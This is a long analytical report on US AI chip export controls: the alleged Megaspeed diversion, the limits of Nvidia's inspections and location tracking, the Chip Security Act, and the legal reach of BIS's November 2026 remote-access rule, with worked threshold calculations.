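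The government took 17 more months to act. In late summer 2025, Teter called BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to ask whether BIS was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. In the following weeks, BIS staff learned that they needed Kessler's approval before contacting Nvidia, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Late that year, the Justice Department, which was pursuing a criminal case, asked BIS to pause its own work. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

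On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that four departments had wanted the listing for months but Commerce "has the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, doubts that the listing has much effect. BIS did not attach the special designation that extends an Entity List entry to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that one of BIS's foreign direct product rules already covers them. The missing designation therefore matters mainly for weaker chips and networking parts. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise the country's data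 centers not to provide space or services to the seven companies, which may matter more for hardware that Megaspeed already has.

### What Nvidia's inspectors counted

By mid-November 2025 Nvidia had visited 12 Megaspeed sites, in buildings owned by eight companies in three countries, and had sent its inventory checks to BIS. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and found that Nvidia had left out about 50,000 of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia replied that it had also checked warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it declined to say how many chips it had found. In mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products.

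Inspectors had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers. Megaspeed's imports give an idea of how many they should have found. In November 2025 Megaspeed imported 17,544 of the newest Blackwell model, the GB300, for about $787 million:

$787,000,000 ÷ 17,544 ≈ $45,000 per chip

If Blackwell hardware made up just half of the $4.6 billion, it was worth $2.3 billion. Some or all of the November shipment may have arrived after the visits, so it is fairer to leave it out:

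($2,300,000,000 − $787,000,000) ÷ $45,000 ≈ 34,000 chips

This is a low estimate, because Blackwells made up more than half of the imports and the older models may have cost less. If Nvidia's account is right, the warehouses must have held roughly 30,000 Blackwell chips.

The chips may have been in storage. A company that bought in a hurry to avoid a license requirement could easily have more servers than places to put them. Based on the power figures used for OBON, 34,000 chips would need over 70 megawatts with cooling. But if most of Megaspeed's earlier Blackwells were still in storage, it is odd that the company imported another 17,544 in November. Perhaps a customer wanted the newest model, or Megaspeed could not cancel the order. Nvidia could largely settle the matter by publishing its count of the chips in warehouses.

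Two of the eight data center operators on Nvidia's list also said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant. Nvidia has not said whether it made its promised return visits to that site or any of the others.

### Deliveries after the block

Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. If these records cover the same goods as Bloomberg's, nearly all of it arrived in November. Nvidia has not explained how the hardware reached a company on its no-sell list. Teter said in November 2026 that the "voluntary block" was still in place.

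Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through partners, which may be part of the answer. A ban on Nvidia's own sales would not automatically stop a partner from filling an order it had already accepted. But the GB300 was only just reaching the market in mid-2025, so partners are very unlikely to have had 17,544 of them in stock when Nvidia imposed the block. Nvidia was probably still supplying the chips for these servers afterward, and it could have asked its partners who the servers were for.

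The block may also have covered only the Singapore parent, not its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. That would be a serious gap, since most of Megaspeed's operations were in Malaysia. BIS had the same problem with its Entity List and tried to fix it with the Affiliates Rule, but a private company can add a subsidiary to its own list without a new regulation.

Nvidia's other statements suggest that the block was less complete than the word implies. In November 2025 the company said it had asked the US government whether it had to cut off business with Megaspeed and was told it did not. Nvidia would have had little reason to ask if it had already stopped all sales in June. In about August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began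 in October 2025, four months after the block. Megaspeed also remained an official Nvidia Cloud Partner into November 2026.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia did put a name on a list in June 2025 but did not make its partners stop deliveries to the subsidiary. It is unclear whether the omission was deliberate.

The list also seems to have had little effect on Megaspeed's wider network. In April 2026 Nvidia applied for a license to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed. Part of its ownership traces back to an investment firm controlled by Alice Huang's sister. Nvidia described the risk of diversion as low, as it and AMD did in every other application in the records Congress released. Nvidia says it never shipped H200s to the company and will not, according to iDNES.cz's *USA povolily téměř 880 tisíc čipů pro Čínu*.

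### Chips in Shanghai and chips for rent in Malaysia

Megaspeed is alleged to have moved chips to China, which would have required a license that it is not known to have had. It is also alleged to have rented chips to Chinese companies from abroad, which was generally lawful at the time unless Megaspeed was itself Chinese under the headquarters test. In that case, it would have needed a license to receive the chips even in Malaysia.

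The best evidence that chips reached China comes from a data center project in Shanghai. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the site and described it as its largest data center, in an unnamed "specific area". Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active there, later pledged a rack of 72 GB300 chips to a Chinese bank as security for a loan. The bank's filing listed the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg traced through a public warranty database to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Gigabyte later confirmed the equipment had first gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia.

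Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site. Other suppliers had customers whose servers ended up with people close to Alice Huang. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Aperia, the company at the center of the Singapore fraud case, bought 22 Dell servers that later turned up at a Shanghai company Huang had founded. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

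Customs records also show that in May 2025 a second company at the Shanghai project, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", but each unit cost $264,108, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for a chassis and close to the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each server with H100s. The records do not show who in Malaysia owned the units.

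Malaysia has required a permit to reexport American AI chips since July 2025. The trade ministry says it never gave one to Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix and is working with customs officers to find out whether any of the subsidiary's chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*. Megaspeed "categorically" denies diverting chips. It also says Singapore ended its own investigation in 2026 without taking action against the company, although The Korea Times reports that Singapore authorities were investigating possible false declarations about Megaspeed's server purchases.

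The renting is much less disputed. Megaspeed leased Nvidia computing power to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, and Nvidia said in 2025 that these services were permitted. In the OBON case, Alibaba said it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers, but this does not rule out renting them in someone else's. The leases could also explain why Megaspeed, which has no well-known product of its own, needed so many chips. If all 136,000 are in Malaysia and Indonesia and used by Alibaba, Megaspeed may have broken no export rule, even though a Chinese company would have received much of the benefit the chip controls were supposed to deny it.

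Nvidia's site visits could only show whether the chips had moved. An inspector could find every chip in its rack in Johor without learning who was using them.

### Whether Nvidia could refuse a favored customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Nvidia said it had looked into Megaspeed and found no evidence that chips had been diverted. Inspections after delivery can confirm that chips are where the buyer said they would be, but they don't necessarily show who is using them remotely.

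Huang testified that Teter decided to block Megaspeed and that he himself learned of it only "sometime later", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. If so, Nvidia's lawyers acted independently in June 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson said that Teter did not know about the affair when he called Kessler.

But Jensen Huang's travel schedule for July 2025 listed a dinner in Beijing with Megaspeed and, two days later, an hour with Alice Huang. It is unknown whether the meetings took place. At best, the chief executive's office was planning to treat Megaspeed as a valued partner a month after the legal department had banned it. The public evidence does not show that Jensen Huang was involved in the deliveries that followed.

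Nvidia's compliance team was also small, with about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees. Headcount is a crude measure, since software can check names against lists and partners do some of the screening. But a team that size, with many other customers to check, could not often inspect a customer with a dozen sites in three countries.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and a vice president in charge of national security risks, who will report to Huang. The Standard's *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight* notes that these reporting lines could concentrate too much power in the chief executive. The compliance officer's access to the board is the most useful part of the change, because the officer can take concerns about a sale to the board even if the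 chief executive wants the sale. The board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls.

### What a site visit can detect

BIS gives sellers no legal power to enter a customer's building, so a seller has to put a right of inspection in its contract or make inspection a condition of future sales and repairs. Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines and to accept inspections in person. The threat of losing supplies is a strong deterrent to a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but a weak one to a front company that plans to disappear after one order.

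A visit can catch large diversions even if the inspector checks only a few machines. Take a customer that has secretly sent away a tenth of its chips. The inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those chips running. The chance that at least one of them is missing is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 1 percent of the chips are gone, the inspector has a 26 percent chance of catching the customer with the same test, and would need to check about 300 serial numbers to raise that chance to 95 percent. For a customer with 136,000 chips, 1 percent is 1,360 chips, worth about $60 million at Blackwell prices.

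The method depends on a complete list of what the customer received. Nvidia's figures for Megaspeed were about 50,000 chips short, and a random sample from an incomplete list cannot detect a chip that is not on it. An inspection is even less reliable if the customer chooses which machines to show. The chips also have to be running, or dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case could pass inspection.

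Checks made after delivery also depend on honest inspectors. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over an alleged scheme to smuggle 74 servers with Blackwell chips to China. A visit also shows only where the chips are that day, and the customer could ship them out the following week.

### Tracking chips by software

Nvidia offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that could cover the time between visits. The customer installs a program that monitors the condition of its chips and can also estimate their location. According to HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát*, the estimate uses signal travel time between the chip and Nvidia's servers, along with other telemetry. It is much less exact than GPS.

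It does not need to be exact to distinguish Malaysia from China. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A signal from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai and back therefore takes at least:

2 × 3,800 ÷ 200 = 38 milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server near Johor in 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers from that server, so it may well be in Johor but cannot be in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because ordinary network traffic can also cause delays. The test also requires a server near the declared site and proof that the reply came from the chip itself, not from another machine using its identity.

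Until late 2026 customers could choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now says it will require the tool for some AI cloud companies outside the United States and let BIS audit the results, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also keep checking sites after delivery. The tool covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers that refuse.

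A smuggler will not run the program in Shanghai, so in practice the tool would reveal a diversion when a chip stops reporting or never starts. That is useful only if somebody follows up, because chips also stop reporting when they break down, lose their connection or sit in storage. If Megaspeed had used the tool in 2025, the Blackwells in its warehouses would have looked the same as Blackwells in China, and Nvidia would still have had to visit the warehouses. But Nvidia would have had a list, by serial number, of the chips that were not reporting, and could have asked about them every month.

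Some customers will object to a supplier collecting data from inside their data centers, particularly if the US government can see it. Nvidia says the program can only send data out and cannot control a chip or switch it off. The company has made the code public so that outsiders can inspect it. It had earlier resisted proposals in Congress for tracking hardware, saying that it does not put "secret tracking devices" in its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. A program that customers knowingly install is easier to defend on privacy grounds than a hidden device, but it is also easier to remove.

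Governments could use the sellers' records more, even without new technology. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies in the country buy its chips. Malaysian customs officers could then examine those buyers' exports more closely.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every advanced AI chip have a means of location verification before it is exported. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a clause that limits this to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if a chip had left its intended destination or been tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen.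 Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose consent was needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final version may let companies comply without a signal from the chip.

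An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia cannot easily make that argument about approximate location now, because it is requiring customers to use a tool that provides it. The objection is stronger against requiring a mechanism that a determined smuggler cannot remove or fool. Commerce would have to decide how strong the mechanism must be, and the 180-day deadline in the original bill favors existing software.

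The duty to report would be a bigger change to the general export rules, which only invite companies to send in tips. Under that duty, Nvidia would have had to report any credible evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips. The duty is still narrower than a bank's, because it covers diverted chips but not customers who merely look suspicious. The location requirement, as drafted in 2025, applies to chips before they are exported, so it would not cover the 136,000 that Megaspeed had already imported.

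## The November 2026 rule: knowing the customer's customer

A location check would have cleared Megaspeed even if all its chips sat in Malaysia doing work for Alibaba. BIS had no rule that plainly covered such an arrangement until November 19, 2026, when "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a license for advanced AI chips going to a foreign data center that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, so the seller has to learn who the data center's customers are.

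In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of the year China would be renting about 24 percent of its computing power from foreign data centers, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that rented capacity was in Southeast Asia.

BIS issued the rule but apparently did not write it. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale's law firm alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether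 to issue the rule. BIS still has to grant the licenses, answer the comments and defend the text.

### What section 744.24 covers

The main addition to the EAR is section 744.24. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an item if all of these conditions hold:

- The item is an advanced AI chip, a server that contains one, or related software or technology. (High-bandwidth memory sold by itself is outside the section.)
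- The item is going to a data center in any foreign country.
- The data center provides, or will provide, computing power to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
- The computing power available to those companies exceeds 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.
- The person making the shipment has "knowledge" of this in the EAR's sense.

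BIS allows no license exceptions and reviews applications case by case. Below, "covered company" means a company that meets the headquarters condition. Most of the covered companies that matter are Chinese.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore rent 757 H100s to covered companies without crossing the line, but not 758. With newer chips it takes far fewer, as calculations in National Law Review (2026) show:

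| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Servers holding 758 H100s draw a little under one megawatt, about a tenth of the level at which BIS's May 2025 guidance asked sellers to look harder. The threshold still leaves room for serious work. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s running for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) perform:

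758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^25 operations

That is a tenth of the 10^26 operations at which Biden's executive order would have required companies to report a training run. A covered company below this limit can train a useful model, but it would need about ten years to reach the order's threshold.

The limit applies to the data center as a whole, not to each tenant. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data center, the total is 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the limit. The section's wording then seems to require a license for every additional chip going to that data center, including chips meant for a German tenant.

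BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between two buildings. Linked data centers are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single pool, even if the link between them is only digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered companies from the rest.

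A tenant may have an easier way around the limit than an operator. Suppose a company in Beijing rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It has 7,000 chips, but no operator has reached 758. If the company connects them all for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but each operator, and whoever sold it the chips, sees only a tenth of the total. Splitting a large training run this way is slow and awkward. It would hinder a company much less if it wanted to run finished models for its users, since those can run at each site independently.

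Section 744.24 also suspends a rule that foreign manufacturers often rely on. Normally, a foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Holland & Knight reports that reexporters cannot use this rule for a machine containing advanced AI chips if they have reason to know it will be put to a restricted use.

### The questions a seller must ask

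Note 3 to the section explains how a seller can show that it lacked knowledge. The seller "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's checks on its customers. Those checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

This goes beyond the headquarters test. A Singapore cloud company with a Singaporean parent may still have a Chinese investor that picks its directors. The wording sets no minimum stake, unlike the suspended Affiliates Rule, which drew the line at 50 percent. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed separated from its Chinese parent in much this way. Holland & Knight thinks the note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If it does not, sellers must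 collect facts about some investors that do not by themselves trigger the license requirement.

According to the rule's preamble, the words "to or for" mean that a data center can be serving a covered company through a tenant that is not one. This happens if the tenant trains "super intelligence" models (the rule's term for AI) for a covered company, helps to train them, or provides them to such a company. Under a literal reading, a software firm in Seoul that rents chips in Tokyo and licenses its model to a bank in Shanghai could push the Tokyo data center toward the limit. The company selling servers to that data center would then need to know about the Seoul firm's customers.

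An invented sale shows how much a seller has to add up. A dealer in California has an order from a data center in Osaka for 50 servers, each with eight H100s. The operator already rents 60 such servers to a Chinese online retailer and plans to rent 30 of the new ones to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shenzhen. That makes 90 servers with 720 chips:

720 × 15,832 ≈ 11.4 million TPP

The sale still needs no license. But the operator has a second building in Kobe, which shares workloads with the first, and there it rents ten more servers to a Chinese game studio:

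800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP

Now the dealer needs a license for all 50 servers. It could learn this only by asking the operator about Kobe.

A data center operator may refuse to discuss its tenants, perhaps because it has promised them confidentiality. BIS treats a data center's "declining or being unable to provide" enough information as a red flag, and presumes the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the red flag before shipping. Under the general rules, an unexplained red flag is only evidence of knowledge and does not create a presumption.

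This should make refusals more consistent. A data center that will not answer one dealer gets the same result from the next if both follow the rule. Under the general guidance, each dealer decided for itself how to treat an incomplete answer. It is less clear what happens if a dealer ships to a data center that did not answer but turns out to have had no Chinese tenants. The dealer is presumed to have known about such tenants, but that presumption may not establish that there were any.

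The presumption also does not address false answers. Buyers in the diversion cases seldom refused to answer, and prosecutors say they supplied certificates, leases and invented end users on request. An operator that wants to hide that Alibaba is a customer can leave it off its customer list, and a dealer has fewer ways to check a list of tenants than to check a lease. The dealer can look up the named companies and consider whether they plausibly need that many chips. An auditor with access to the operator's invoices could check the list much more effectively, but BIS does not require one.

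### Chips that are already installed

The rule continues to apply after delivery. According to National Law Review, a seller that ships without a license must inform the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require BIS's authorization, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing one's customer. That guidance, Supplement No. 3, is not binding on American exporters, but sellers must now tell foreign data centers to follow it.

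BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)". If an operator in Frankfurt that has never had a Chinese tenant leases 800 H100s to Baidu, it needs a license, even though the servers stay in their racks and keep the same owner. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone in possession of the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. American companies are not exempt, so Amazon would need a license for the same lease there.

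Data centers that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. After that, an unlicensed operator that keeps serving those customers may "face future export restrictions". An operator must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it, so it depends on how quickly BIS can decide. By then, BIS will have had less than a month to read the public comments.

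BIS can also impose the license requirement on a particular company by informing it in a letter that specified items pose an unacceptable risk of ending up in the restricted use. The company then can't claim it didn't know about the risk.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A data center may provide covered companies with any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system" if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content to users. TikTok's parent company, which rents capacity in Johor, and any large online retailer are obvious candidates.

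The exemption excludes systems that incorporate generative models, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The distinction makes sense as policy because ranking videos has little military use, but it is hard to check because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. "Exclusively" means that a tenant who trains a chatbot on spare capacity at night loses the exemption, but enforcing this requires someone to detect the training. Modern recommender systems also borrow techniques from language models, which will make the boundary harder to draw.

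### Five countries, and the United States

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will rent the computing power. BIS chose the five because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

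This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so an American operator still has to count its covered tenants. The results can look odd side by side:

| Data center | Covered tenants | Does a shipment of H100s need a license? |
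|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Johor | None | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| American-owned, in Johor | Alibaba, with 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor | None | Yes |
| German-owned, in Frankfurt | None | No, but the seller needs the customer checks |
| German-owned, in Frankfurt | Alibaba, with 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| American-owned, in Virginia | Alibaba, with 1,000 H100s | No |

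The last row follows from the wording of the regulations. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center have not left the country, and that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. Alibaba can therefore rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Johor without a license. No general rule requires the Virginia operator to verify Alibaba's identity, because the Commerce Department never adopted the identity checks it proposed in 2024.

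American investigators can serve a subpoena in Virginia, and the government could cut off a customer there more easily than in Johor. Diversion isn't much of a concern there. But BIS says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions remotely, and a model trained in Virginia is just as useful to them as one trained in Johor. The arrangement also favors American cloud companies, which can offer Chinese customers something their foreign competitors cannot.

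### The rule beside a bank's duties

The rule indirectly brings customer identification to foreign data centers. The seller must collect evidence that the data center has identified its tenants, including evidence about owners, and keep it for BIS, but does not have to identify the tenants itself. This gives the data center a commercial reason to run a customer identification program, since it cannot buy chips without one. The data center also has to monitor its tenants to some extent, because a new lease or a change of ownership could take it over the limit.

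BIS now receives more reports, but none resembles a bank's report of a suspicious transaction. The monthly reports list goods sent to American companies in the five countries, and those companies are presumably the least suspicious recipients there. The recommender reports describe arrangements that the parties believe are lawful. A dealer that turns away an evasive data center still has no duty to tell anyone and no legal protection if it does.

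Sellers also don't face scheduled yearly examinations of the quality of their customer checks, though BIS can ask for the checks. Liability has moved closer to the banking model, since a seller that never collected the information will find it hard to deny knowledge. But a bank can be liable simply for having a weak program, while a seller's liability still arises from a shipment.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

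BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to claim more authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, by regulating a service that foreign companies provide. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the statute to remote access through cloud services, which suggests it thought it needed the extension. The bill had some support in both parties, but Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

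The support for the bill is awkward for BIS, but it does not prove that BIS lacks the power already. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have, because a clear statute is easier to defend. BIS's position is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others.

BIS has a strong legal basis for restricting new sales. Section 744.24 requires a license for shipping a chip, and BIS has long restricted shipments because of what the recipient will do with the goods, which here could include renting the chip to Alibaba. Under the 2009 opinion, the cloud provider's service was not an export, but that does not prevent BIS from blocking further chip shipments to the provider.

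Chips already abroad are a harder case. In the Frankfurt example, the operator neither exports the chip nor hands it over, so BIS has to argue that a new tenant amounts to a new end use. The operator can reply that the end use is still renting out computing power and that only the customer has changed. It could add that the customer never receives the chip and so is not its end user in the ordinary sense. Both readings seem possible, and the operator's is close to what BIS itself said in 2009.

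The 90-day provision looks weakest because an operator that signed its leases in 2025 and has changed nothing since has made no export, reexport or transfer for a license to authorize. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a license would lift. This difficulty may explain why BIS threatens future export restrictions. It can withhold chips from an operator without proving that the old leases were unlawful.

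For that reason the legal question may matter less in practice than on paper. A cloud company that needs to buy more chips next year has little to gain from winning a dispute over chips it already has. Operators have the most reason to press the legal argument if they have bought all the chips they need or now expect to buy Chinese ones.

### What "for an entity" meant in 2023

The second dispute is over what the rules already required before November 2026. The 2023 headquarters test, in section 744.23, requires a license to ship advanced AI chips "for an entity" that counts as a covered company. Most companies understood this to cover chips that such an entity would receive. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS asserted that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to those cases. According to BIS, it also applied if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser,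 or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, using more than half of its total computing power. BIS advised companies that had violated the requirement under this reading to disclose their violations.

This older control's threshold is a share rather than a fixed amount, so a rental can exceed one threshold but not the other. A data center with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company provides 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold. But 60 percent is more than half, so under BIS's interpretation the data center already needed a license under the older control. A data center with 100,000 H100s that rents 10,000 to a Chinese company provides 158 million TPP, far over the new threshold, but the older control doesn't apply because 10 percent is less than half.

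BIS has a reasonable textual argument, because "for" is broader than "to". If a company in Beijing pays for servers and has an associate in Kuala Lumpur take delivery, it is natural to say that the servers are "for" the Beijing company. That description is less natural when a Malaysian operator buys servers for its own business and later finds that its largest tenant is Chinese.

BIS's conduct between 2023 and 2026 makes the wider reading hard to accept. Its May 2025 warning about supplying cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies applied only if the supplier knew of a weapons or military intelligence use. If every data center used mainly by Chinese companies already needed a license, that condition would have been pointless in many of the cases BIS described. BIS was also supporting a bill to give it power over remote access. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance on this very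 requirement, which Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) summarizes as covering exports to Chinese-headquartered companies located elsewhere. That summary does not suggest that a data center's tenant could also trigger the requirement.

National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive. A Morrison Foerster client alert describes the agency's claims about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". A company facing a penalty would have a strong argument that it lacked fair warning, particularly if it had rented openly to Chinese customers.

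The stakes are large because renting was widespread. If Alibaba used most of Megaspeed's computing power, on BIS's reading Megaspeed's suppliers may have needed licenses even if no chip went to China. Suppliers that did not know who was renting would still have a defense. Nvidia would have a weaker claim to that defense because it said in 2025 that Megaspeed's services to Chinese customers were permitted, which implies that it knew about those services.

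Companies now have to decide whether to disclose. Disclosing can lower a penalty, which deliberately withholding the information can raise, but it also concedes a reading of the law that a court might reject. General Prohibition 10 makes the decision more urgent because, as BIS reads it, it could also cover repairs to the servers.

### Responses from industry, Malaysia and Singapore

Industry will respond formally in comments due by January 19. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise. In Malaysia, the bank CIMB estimated that the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This worst case assumes six months of disruption at data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.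 Data centers and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the country has a lot to lose even if the effect on overall growth is small.

Malaysia's government has mostly promised to cooperate. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once he officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply." He added that the companies running the country's largest data centers are mostly Western and use them for their own needs. If so, the exclusion for American recipients will exempt many of these companies from the five-country requirement.

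Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was describing a condition on chips that American companies make in Malaysia and may export only to the United States, whereas the November rule restricts chips coming into Malaysian data centers and the customers who rent them. He may have had a different part of the trade negotiations in mind. In any case, BIS does not need Malaysia's agreement to refuse a license, and Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further license rules.

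Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on companies there but said "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. Wong was more worried about local companies' access to chips than about the trade that passes through Singapore. The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reports that two ministries have begun talks with affected companies and with the United States about keeping that access open.

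Wong also said the government tracks the advanced chips in Singapore's data centers and knows "exactly how they are deployed", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. BIS could use such records to check what an operator tells a chip seller about its tenants. But the records cover only chips physically in Singapore, and Wong said Megaspeed's chips were never there.

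## How many chips got through, and who was punished

No government has published a count of the chips smuggled to China, though Singapore's government says it can account for the advanced chips in its own country's data centers. The totals come instead from researchers, reporters and unnamed officials. Researchers' central estimates are in the hundreds of thousands of chips. Yet as of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have penalized any chip designer, server maker or cloud provider for poor screening of AI chip buyers.

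### Estimates of the total

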